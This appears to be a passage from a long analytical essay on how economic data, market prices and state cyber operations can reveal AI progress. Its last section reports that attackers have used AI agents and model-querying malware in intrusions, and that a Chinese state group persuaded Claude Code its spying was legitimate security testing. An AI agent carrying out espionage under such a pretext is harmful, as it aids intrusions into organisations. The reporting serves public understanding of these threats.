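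Todd therefore also watches the price of renting chips. It used to fall by about 30% a year as newer chips came out, but it rose by about 30% in the four months before he wrote. This may be because AI agents had become good enough to make an hour of computing more valuable, or because supply was short. The higher price of memory chips is consistent with both explanations. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour, and Todd estimates that each can run about ten copies of a GPT-5-level model. He thinks the price could approach $50 an hour, a typical American white-collar wage, if AI could fully replace remote workers. The $2 price shows that buyers did not yet value the models' work that highly.

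Revenue also lags behind capability. Anthropic finished training Mythos before the end of March 2026 but let only selected customers use it, so the model can have contributed very little in the quarter when the company's revenue tripled. Most of that growth must have come from weaker models already on sale.

### The falling price of a given capability

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and the price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18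 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. A budget of $300 would have paid for 1,000 questions with o3 and 750,000 with Luna.

The 13-fold figure averages very different rates. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Benchmark questions are also easier to price than real work. A company that uses AI agents has to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and those costs have probably fallen much more slowly.

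Revenue can understate growth in use when prices fall. If a developer's revenue triples in a year while the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold, its models would be doing 39 times as much work, assuming customers stay at the same level of performance. Many customers move to newer and more expensive models, so the increase is probably smaller. But even if a developer's revenue is flat, its models could be doing several times as much work as a year earlier.

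National statisticians also have to judge how much of a price change reflects better quality, because they estimate real output by dividing spending by a price index. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If the index treats a more capable product as just a more expensive one, the statistics record inflation instead of extra output.

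A falling price is a sign that a capability has spread. The price of a given level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter, and two years later it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then remove. If so, part of the early fall comes from lower profit margins rather than better technology. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so prices may be partly subsidised.

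### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI can do part of a job, employers may need fewer people for it, and they can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect, then compared the most exposed two fifths with the rest.

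Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses. Most of the decline seems to have come from reduced hiring.

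The gap remains after allowing for interest rates and remote work, and after leaving out technology companies. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do whole tasks rather than as an assistant, a pattern that rising interest rates would not obviously produce.

However, the researchers call their results descriptive and caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The comparison can also exaggerate job losses, because a graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other.

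The timing of the gap's growth weakens the case for using it as a measure of capability. The gap reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025 and grew by another four percentage points in the following 11 months. That is no faster than the earlier average, although the models improved enormously over that time. Employers may be acting on their expectations of AI, or using AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted to make.

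Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in a national household survey. They looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was entering the job market. Unemployment is always nearly two percentage points higher in those months, so they compared the figures with previous summers. They found no significant rise in unemployment, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

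Both studies can be right, because young people who can't get jobs exposed to AI may find others. The survey also includes far fewer young graduates than the payroll data, so it could miss a small effect. Evidence from Denmark casts more direct doubt on AI's role. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found the same age pattern there, but no connection between a company's employment changes and whether it encouraged its staff to use AI.

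American companies report that AI has had very little effect on their employment. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the answers were much the same two years earlier, when far fewer companies used AI. The survey counts companies, not workers, and a manager might not count a vacancy the company never advertised as a fall in employment.

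### GDP growth from building and from using AI

AI can raise GDP because people build data centres or because it makes workers more productive. Only the productivity gain depends on what the models can do, because construction adds the same amount to this year's GDP whether the finished data centres run a capable model or sit idle.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small because GDP counts what a country produces, and he assumes that 75% of the extra data-centre spending went on imports. That spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, so about 0.3% went to American producers. Adding the effect of higher share prices on consumer spending brings the total to about 0.6%. He left out any productivity gains from AI, of which he writes, "If you squint, you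 can see signs of it".

The productivity J-curve, a theory that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed in 2021, is one explanation of why such gains may be hard to see. Companies that adopt a major new technology have to retrain staff, reorganise work and clean up their data. The hours staff spend on this count as an input in the official statistics, but most of what they create, such as a better way of working, does not count as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first. Later the company earns more from the new methods, and the statistics record this gain but not the earlier investment that produced it.

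Employees at a hypothetical company work the same number of hours each year, but 10% of the staff spend the second year redesigning the company's work around AI.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| New methods and training, which they don't count | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per hour | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

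The statistics show productivity falling by 10% and then rising by 28%. The company was just as productive in the second year as in the first, but the statistics left out some of what it made. The 28% rise is also misleading, because part of it reverses the false fall and part is the return on the second year's investment. Because companies start at different times, the figures for a whole economy could stay flat for several years and then rise. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that by 2017, this kind of investment around computers and software had left official US productivity figures well below the true level.

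Brynjolfsson thinks the rise in productivity growth has begun. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade, and his view that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase". The estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Carollo and colleagues agree that productivity growth has risen but think most of the rise began before generative AI was widespread. The economic tracker published by Brynjolfsson's own Stanford laboratory shows no break from recent levels in labour productivity.

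The J-curve is plausible, but it makes productivity figures harder to use as evidence. An analyst who believes in it can attribute a fall in productivity to investment, a flat period to investment and returns cancelling out, and a rise to returns on earlier investment. Testing the theory would require a separate measure of how much companies are investing in new ways of working.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

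The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2021 what the statistics would look like if AI were about to cause explosive growth. He defined an economic singularity as the point after which improvements in AI and information technology lead to further improvements and growth rises rapidly. This requires machines that can replace workers in nearly all tasks, because the tasks that still need people would otherwise limit growth in the rest of the economy.

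Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the singularity is near. If it is, capital (machines, buildings and software) should substitute easily for labour. Productivity growth should rise, and so should capital's share of national income, as owners of machines earn what workers used to. Capital per unit of output should also rise, along with information technology's share of capital. Finally, standard accounts should miss a growing amount of productivity growth. He concluded that the singularity was "not near".

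The Stanford Digital Economy Lab turned Nordhaus's tests into a regularly updated set of 12 indicators, launched as the Takeoff Tracker and now called the Transformation Tracker. *Tracking the economic singularity* explains that the lab kept three of the tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped two because nobody produces reliable and regular figures for them. It also dropped capital per unit of output because that ratio could move either way, as highly automated factories might produce more from each machine. The lab then added indicators such as energy use and real interest rates.

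To classify an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to its values up to 2019, allowing for ups and downs that last several years. They then simulate many paths for the years since, all centred on the trend's level in 2010. An actual value higher than 80% of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. A value in the lowest 20% counts as contradictory.

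| Reading in May 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy consumption; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share of the value added along supply chains |
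| Contradictory | None |

Total factor productivity is the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital. The laboratory sees no decisive evidence of takeoff in these readings.

Five of the 12 indicators are above the 80% line, whereas chance alone would put two or three there if nothing had changed since 2010. But because the comparison is with 2010, an indicator can reach the strong category just by continuing an old trend. The laboratory describes both of its strong indicators as long-running rises that show no signs of stopping. It chose this method deliberately because it considers a lasting trend towards capital to be evidence of a shift, but a trend that started before modern AI is poor evidence of what modern AI can do.

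Data centres probably account for much of the mild readings for equipment and electricity, so those readings would rise with spending on AI whether or not the models were any good. The indicators closest to AI's effects on production, such as output and productivity growth, are all neutral.

### Capable models and flat productivity

Flat productivity growth is strong evidence that AI does not yet do a large share of the economy's work. If it did, output per worker would be rising too fast for reorganisation costs to mask the increase for long.

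Productivity growth is much weaker evidence about what the models can do. Suppose AI cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy. Productivity then rises by about 1.5%, or half a percentage point a year if companies take three years to adopt it. That would be remarkable for one technology, but it is less than half the difference between productivity growth in 2025 and its average over the previous decade, so economists could easily argue for years about whether it had happened. Carollo and colleagues find that most American companies still make little or no use of AI, and this limits the effect of even an excellent model.

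A model that nobody outside the developer can use has almost no effect on national productivity. The chance of flat productivity figures might be 95% if a laboratory had made a breakthrough in the past year, and 98% if it had not. An analyst who started with a 10% probability of a breakthrough would lower it only to about 9.7% after seeing flat figures.

Productivity at AI developers would be a much earlier indicator, but most available figures are staff estimates. Anthropic's researchers estimated in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, and later that Mythos had quadrupled it. Todd doubts the gains were this large, partly because a METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the true gain was about 1.6-fold. Since research also needs computing power, Todd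 thinks this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Output statistics are also a poor guide to which country is ahead in AI, because they reflect where people use AI rather than where it was developed. If a Chinese laboratory released a much better open-weight model, American companies could download it the same day, and the gains might appear first in American productivity.

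## What market prices say about expected AI progress

Unlike employment and output figures, which record what AI has already done, share and bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they can move before a technology has earned any money.

Suppose a company's shares will be worth $20 if a secret product works and $5 if it fails, and outsiders put the chance of success at 20%. The shares should trade at about $8. Someone who knows that the product works can profit by buying at any price below $20, and that buying pushes the price up. Other investors notice the rise, suspect that somebody knows something, and buy too. Because the price is public, its rise can give an outside analyst indirect evidence about the product.

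Market prices reflect what informed people know only if those people have money and are free to trade. Insider-trading law now restricts many of the best-informed people, though it doesn't stop outsiders from trading on a secret they have worked out from public clues.

### Armen Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He and his colleagues knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb and wondered which metal it used. The candidates included lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. Their colleague Herman Kahn knew but refused to tell them.

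Alchian looked up the producers of each metal in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen sharply, while the others had hardly moved. He correctly concluded that the metal was lithium and circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND's management quickly told him to withdraw.

The memo is lost, but Newhard (2014) reconstructed the study in *The stock market speaks*, using prices printed in the Wall Street Journal. He thinks the study concerned Castle Bravo, the test on 1 March 1954 of the first American hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel.

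| Date | Lithium Corporation share price |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 |
| Mid-September 1953 (the year's low) | $3.50 |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 |
| 26 February 1954 (last trading day before the test) | $8.875 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

The shares rose 73% in the two months before the test and another 48% in the three weeks after it. They gained 461% over all of 1954, while the beryllium, thallium and thorium producers that Newhard tracked gained between 61% and 64%, and the Dow Jones index gained 43%.

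These figures support the story but don't match the way Alchian told it. He remembered the price going from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test, and then stabilising. It was actually close to $5 at the end of December, reached $13 only after the test, and then more than doubled. He may have misremembered the dates or written the memo later than he thought.

The date of the memo matters because lithium's role was already partly public by then. Popular Science had speculated in 1952 that the metal might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called it "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named Lithium Corporation as a producer. The shares gained 49% that January. Unless they jumped in the last two trading days of the month, most of that gain came before the article, which is consistent with informed buying. But the company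 had also reported in November that nine-month profits had risen to $113,071 from $16,446 a year earlier, and demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was growing fast.

Alchian's method probably pointed to lithium, but by February 1954 a newspaper reader could have reached the same answer, which later retellings leave out. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose argument about interest rates is discussed below, write that the shares rose 461% after the tests were announced, with no public information about lithium's use. The 461% includes the two months before the test, and the Journal had already published the information about lithium.

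### Working out what prices would have done anyway

Alchian's comparison was an early event study, which compares price movements around a dated piece of news with what they would otherwise have been:

abnormal return = actual return − normal return

The difficult part is estimating the normal return. Lithium Corporation gained 28% in March 1954. Its price had fallen slightly over 1953, so an analyst using that year as a guide would treat nearly the whole gain as abnormal. But the shares had risen by an average of 17% a month over the previous three months, and by that standard the abnormal return was only 11%. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) supported Alchian's conclusion with stricter tests, although the results depended somewhat on the period used to define normal returns.

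Alchian's comparison was also unusually easy to interpret because Lithium Corporation was small and sold little besides lithium. Newhard left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse because nuclear materials were too small a part of their business to move their shares. Analysts of AI face the same problem with Alphabet and Microsoft. Their shares respond to news about advertising, office software and much else, which could easily hide the effect of a secret advance in one laboratory.

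### Interest rates and the Ramsey rule

Bond prices avoid this problem because they don't depend on any one company's profits. They are a possible measure of how much investors expect AI to change the whole economy. The connection comes from the Ramsey rule, a standard result in the economics of growth:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, after inflation. ρ (rho) is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive then. g is the expected growth rate of consumption. θ (theta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves what an extra dollar is worth to them.

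To see where the rule comes from, suppose that θ is 1, ρ is 1%, and people expect to consume 10% more next year. An extra dollar next year will be worth about 10% less to them because they will be richer, and about another 1% less because they are impatient. They will lend a dollar today only if they get back about $1.11, so the real interest rate has to be about 11%. If they expected growth of only 2%, a rate of about 3% would be enough. Raising expected growth from 2% to 10% therefore raises the real rate by eight percentage points. With θ at 2, it would rise by 16.

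The risk of extinction raises real interest rates by raising ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. If people think there is an extra 1% chance each year that everyone will die, they have less reason to save, and the real rate rises by about one percentage point.

Chow and his co-authors used this reasoning in an online post in January 2023 and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They define transformative AI as technology that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that real interest rates would rise if people expected such AI, whether they thought it would make them rich or kill them. Share prices are less useful, because extinction would make shares worthless and higher interest rates could lower their value even if AI went well.

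In one model, transformative AI has an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance of causing extinction. The model is used to calculate how much various forecasts of when such AI will arrive should add to the 30-year real interest rate.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Addition to the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
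| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

At the end of 2022, the actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%, and none of the real rates in their data had exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years, and not much to it arriving within 30 to 50.

The bottom rows of the table are much easier to rule out than the top ones. Real rates rose by about two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, war and tighter monetary policy. An extra half point from AI would be almost impossible to detect among movements of that size.

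So far investors have been right that growth would stay ordinary, even though AI models have improved enormously. Low interest rates were evidence about future consumption, not about what the models would be able to do. Since autumn 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools users' predictions, have put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 above 95%. Someone could agree with them and still buy a 30-year bond if they expected businesses to take decades to make full use of the technology.

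### Why investors might not bet on transformative AI

One reply is that too few investors have thought seriously about AI for their views to affect the price. Bond investors show no confidence that another industrial revolution is close, but in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin himself describes people in San Francisco who are committing their careers and tens of billions of dollars to that idea.

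Chow and colleagues answer that ignoring AI would be very expensive for investors. They estimate that US government bonds would lose about $1 trillion if rates on bonds with maturities over ten years rose by three percentage points. Professional investors have good reason to look into a possible loss of that size.

However, betting on higher rates is risky. Suppose an investor borrows long-term bonds and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If a one-point rise in rates cuts the bonds' price by about 20%, the investor gains about 20% from that rise and loses about as much from a one-point fall. The position may have to stay open for years, and a lender who demands more security can force the investor to close it at a loss before the forecast comes true. Even if the forecast is right, the investor can't collect if AI kills everyone, and the winnings are worth much less if AI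 makes everyone rich. A person could therefore be sure that transformative AI is coming and sensibly decide not to make the trade.

The bet has done well since 2022 because the 30-year real rate has risen by about 1.4 points. It would have earned roughly 28% on such bonds, before the cost of holding the position, but AI may have had little to do with the rise in rates.

Other replies question whether AI would raise rates at all. People who are unsure how rich they will be may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers more than one thing. If growth brings new kinds of goods, such as cures for ageing, people might save to afford them.

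The gains could also be very unequal. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI makes people who own risky assets much richer, while those whose saving sets the interest rate on safe bonds gain little. In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter less, because the rich have the most influence on asset prices and would want to spend some of their future wealth early.

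In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the prospect of transformative AI instead raises interest rates well before the technology arrives. Since reasonable assumptions can produce either a rise or a fall in rates, a low interest rate is weaker evidence against transformative AI than the Ramsey rule alone implies.

### Real rates at the end of 2026

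The US 10-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 30-year real rate passed 3% in August, close to its highest since 2008, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (AI infrastructure bonds push up real yields, 2026). These rates are high by recent standards but far below what the model predicts for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

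Analysts disagree about how much of the rise in bond yields comes from AI. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links it to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and others had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. If this is the cause, higher yields mostly reflect spending on data centres, which already appears in company accounts.

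Strategists at the bank ING think AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates, mostly because investors expect faster growth, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). If AI explained the same share of the whole rise in the 30-year real rate since 2022, it would account for about 0.3 percentage points. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would have a larger effect.

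ING considers inflation and government deficits more important. Inflation is a doubtful explanation for the 2026 rise, since *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in 10-year rates between February and September was in real rates. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames deficits. Brooks argues that if the AI boom had been holding long-term rates up, they should have fallen when AI shares dropped sharply in early November, but they barely changed. The test is sensible, but a single week isn't much evidence, and other news could have hidden a small effect.

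### Bond yields around model releases

Looking at many dates reduces the influence of unrelated news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) studies US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The dates run from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The main window covers 30 trading days, or about six weeks, on either side of a release, and a shorter one covers 15.

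Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. The researchers used a regression that adds up the effects of every release whose window includes a given day. They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus users moved their forecast date for general AI earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around each one.

Bond yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect faster progress.

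To check whether this could be due to chance, they picked 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and counted how often a set produced a movement as extreme. The table gives these probabilities, corrected for the number of bonds they tested.

| Releases | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
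| 17 with forecasts moving earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 with forecasts moving later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

A second test, which kept the real release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results, with probabilities of 0.030 and 0.120 for the 17 faster-progress releases. The effect kept the same direction when the researchers dropped any one, two or three dates, but for some combinations it was no longer statistically significant. One of the dates, the joint release of GPT-4 and Claude on 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

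The releases and bond yields are probably connected in some way, but the timing is odd. Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Outside testers do sometimes see a model early (METR had GPT-4.5 a week before the public), but it is hard to believe that a few testers could move one of the largest markets in the world. Rumours might have reached more investors. Companies may also tend to release models when yields are falling for other reasons, although the researchers found no sign of this when they compared the releases with central bank meetings, technology conferences and official data announcements.

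The basic interest-rate argument also predicts a rise, not a fall, after good news about AI. With θ at 2, the researchers' simple model implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would add up to almost 1.5 percentage points a year, which is very hard to believe.

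The evidence narrows the possible explanations a little. A change in the probability of extinction alone should not affect the price of ordinary bonds relative to inflation-linked ones, because extinction would make both equally worthless. That relative price did change for longer-term bonds, so something else must have been involved. Greater uncertainty about future growth explained very little in the study's model.

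The researchers could not tell most of the remaining explanations apart. Good news about AI might make bond buyers expect to lose out to shareholders, as in Maresca's model, or it might enrich wealthy people who save most of what they gain. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation. The study is therefore better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than of what they expect from it.

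### Capability, competition and sentiment

When prices move after an AI announcement, investors may have learned that AI is more capable than they expected, that one company has beaten another, or nothing new. An analyst can try to distinguish these cases by comparing companies that each kind of news should affect differently.

| What investors have learned | The developer's shares | Rival developers' shares | Shares in companies whose work AI could replace |
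|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general can do more | Up | Up or down | Down |
| One developer has overtaken the others | Up | Down | Little change |
| Nothing, but they have become more pessimistic about technology | Down | Down | Down |

The patterns are only rough guides, and one announcement can carry several kinds of news, as DeepSeek's did when technology shares fell in January 2025. Prices may also stay the same or fall after the release of a very capable model if investors had expected something better. Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in Nvidia's shares or the wider American stock market around the 30 releases, perhaps because investors had already priced in steady progress.

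Another approach is to compare releases with similar capabilities but different consequences for competition, such as closed and open-weight models. Björkegren made this comparison in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and, as Andrews and Farboodi report, found that bond yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. If investors cared only about capability, yields should have moved in the same direction around both. Investors also seem to care about who stands to profit, although few open releases are important enough to include in such a comparison.

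Market prices can move without any change in AI capability or news about it. The stock market fell in February 2026 after an essay by the research firm Citrini spread widely. The essay, written as if from June 2028, described AI replacing office workers and consumer spending collapsing. Halperin saw the fall as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though he found the essay's economics unconvincing, and his interviewer said only that the essay "allegedly" caused it. Investors may have realised that they had neglected a real risk, or a vivid story may just have frightened them.

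An analyst who sees prices fall suddenly should therefore check whether a new fact, such as a test result or a product that customers can try, came out first. If none did, the fall might still come from private knowledge, but a change of mood is a much more common cause.

### Prediction markets and insiders

Prediction markets cover narrower questions, typically whether a company will release a named model by a certain date. A contract pays $1 if it does and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%.

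If the price goes from 20 to 70 cents in two days without any public news, the odds have risen from 1:4 to 7:3, as if traders had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9. The buyer may be an employee who knows the launch date, someone who has found the model's name in an app, or someone who wants to start a rumour. Many of these markets are small enough for one person with a few thousand dollars to move the price.

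Insider trading can make the price more accurate, which an analyst who only wants to know the launch date might welcome. But it breaches the employee's duty to the company, and an employee who can influence the schedule could delay a launch to win a bet. Traders who expect to lose to insiders also become reluctant to take part, which leaves fewer people to correct an inaccurate price.

Even an accurate price on such a contract indicates only when a model will launch, not when the capability first existed. Bets are also settled on public facts, so a bet on a model that its developer keeps secret cannot be settled.

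## What state cyber operations show about AI capability

A government that has a powerful AI model doesn't need to sell or patent it. But if it uses the model to break into foreign networks, it leaves traces on other people's machines, and the owners or their security firms may publish what they find. Few other public records cover states' secret use of AI.

### From intrusion to public report

An intrusion becomes public only after somebody has detected it, worked out who was responsible and decided to publish.

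| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Intrusion to detection | 14 days for all intrusions, 122 days for espionage (medians for 2025) |
| Detection to attribution | Days or weeks if investigators already know the group; about four to eight months for a formal accusation by a government |
| Attribution to publication | One to three months for a company's report |

The detection figures come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The true delays are probably longer, because Mandiant can only time intrusions that someone eventually found. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM spying software stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so when such a long intrusion is found, the evidence of how the intruders got in is gone, along with anything it might have shown about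 AI.

The other two rows are rough estimates from individual cases. Governments are slow to publicly attribute an operation, that is, to say who carried it out. The United States formally blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds espionage campaign in April 2021, four months after its discovery. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive attack in June 2017. Companies are usually quicker. According to CyberInsider, Google disclosed an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 on 8 September, 10 to 23 weeks after it happened.

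A typical espionage operation therefore appears in a company's report about six months after it began, and a government's accusation may take eight months to a year. An analyst should compare the operation with the AI models that existed when it took place. An operation that a security firm described in December 2026 probably began around June, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### How investigators recognise AI

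The best evidence is the AI provider's record of what users asked for. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked.

Investigators who can't see the prompts rely on what the attackers left behind. Some malicious programs contact a language model while they run, and some attackers leave instructions for their AI tools on a server. Code style can also be a clue. In the same report, Google said with high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Their program was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. Another program, from a group with suspected links to Russia, checked the computer's daylight-saving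 setting 32 times. Google thinks a language model wrote these useless checks to make the program look harmless.

AI-written code is weak evidence that AI ran an attack, since ordinary programmers also use AI and a person may have directed every step. The title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst. If he is right, investigators learn little from finding AI-written code in an intrusion. Careful attackers can also remove comments that suggest AI wrote the code, or add such comments to code they wrote themselves.

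Attacks can also speed up for reasons other than AI. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, and Kutscher reports that the median time before this happened fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's explanation is that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in.

### From translation to automated attacks

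Microsoft and OpenAI published the first joint account of states using language models in February 2024. They named five groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate documents, research targets, draft phishing messages and fix simple code. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attacks, and OpenAI thought its models added little to what attackers could do with ordinary tools. In October 2025, OpenAI still said its malicious users were adding AI to old methods to work faster.

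By then states had also started to build models into their malware. In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency team described a program, later called PROMPTSTEAL, that got commands from a language model while running on victims' computers. The team linked it to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in November 2025 that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive and had begun using such programs in real operations.

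Google's 2026 reports describe further rapid change. In February, Security Affairs' *Google* reported the company's finding that groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using AI for research, choosing targets and phishing. Google's May report included the criminals' zero-day and a suspected Chinese group that had used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company. In September, Google described a criminal who used several AI agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. But Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

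*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that studied new security fixes for widely used software, worked out which flaw each one repaired, and attacked computers that still had the flaw. Google believes that no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion. However, Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that Google placed the current threat at "Stage 5" of its scale, which still involves at least one human operator. Somebody presumably built the system and switched it on, so "fully automated" describes only the attacks.

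Otto also reports that Google recorded 22 zero-days exploited by attackers in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025, a rise that might reflect AI. If zero-days arrived independently at a rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 450 months. But they don't arrive independently, because one group may use several at once. Defenders with better AI tools may also be catching more of them. In 2025, attackers were already using many flaws before a fix existed, and Mandiant did not consider that year's breaches to be the direct result of AI. The August figure is suggestive, but I would want several more months like it before giving it much weight.

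### Anthropic's report and its critics

Anthropic published the most disputed case on 13 November 2025. In mid-September the company had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and investigated for about ten days. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group had persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate security testing, and the spying succeeded in a small number of cases.

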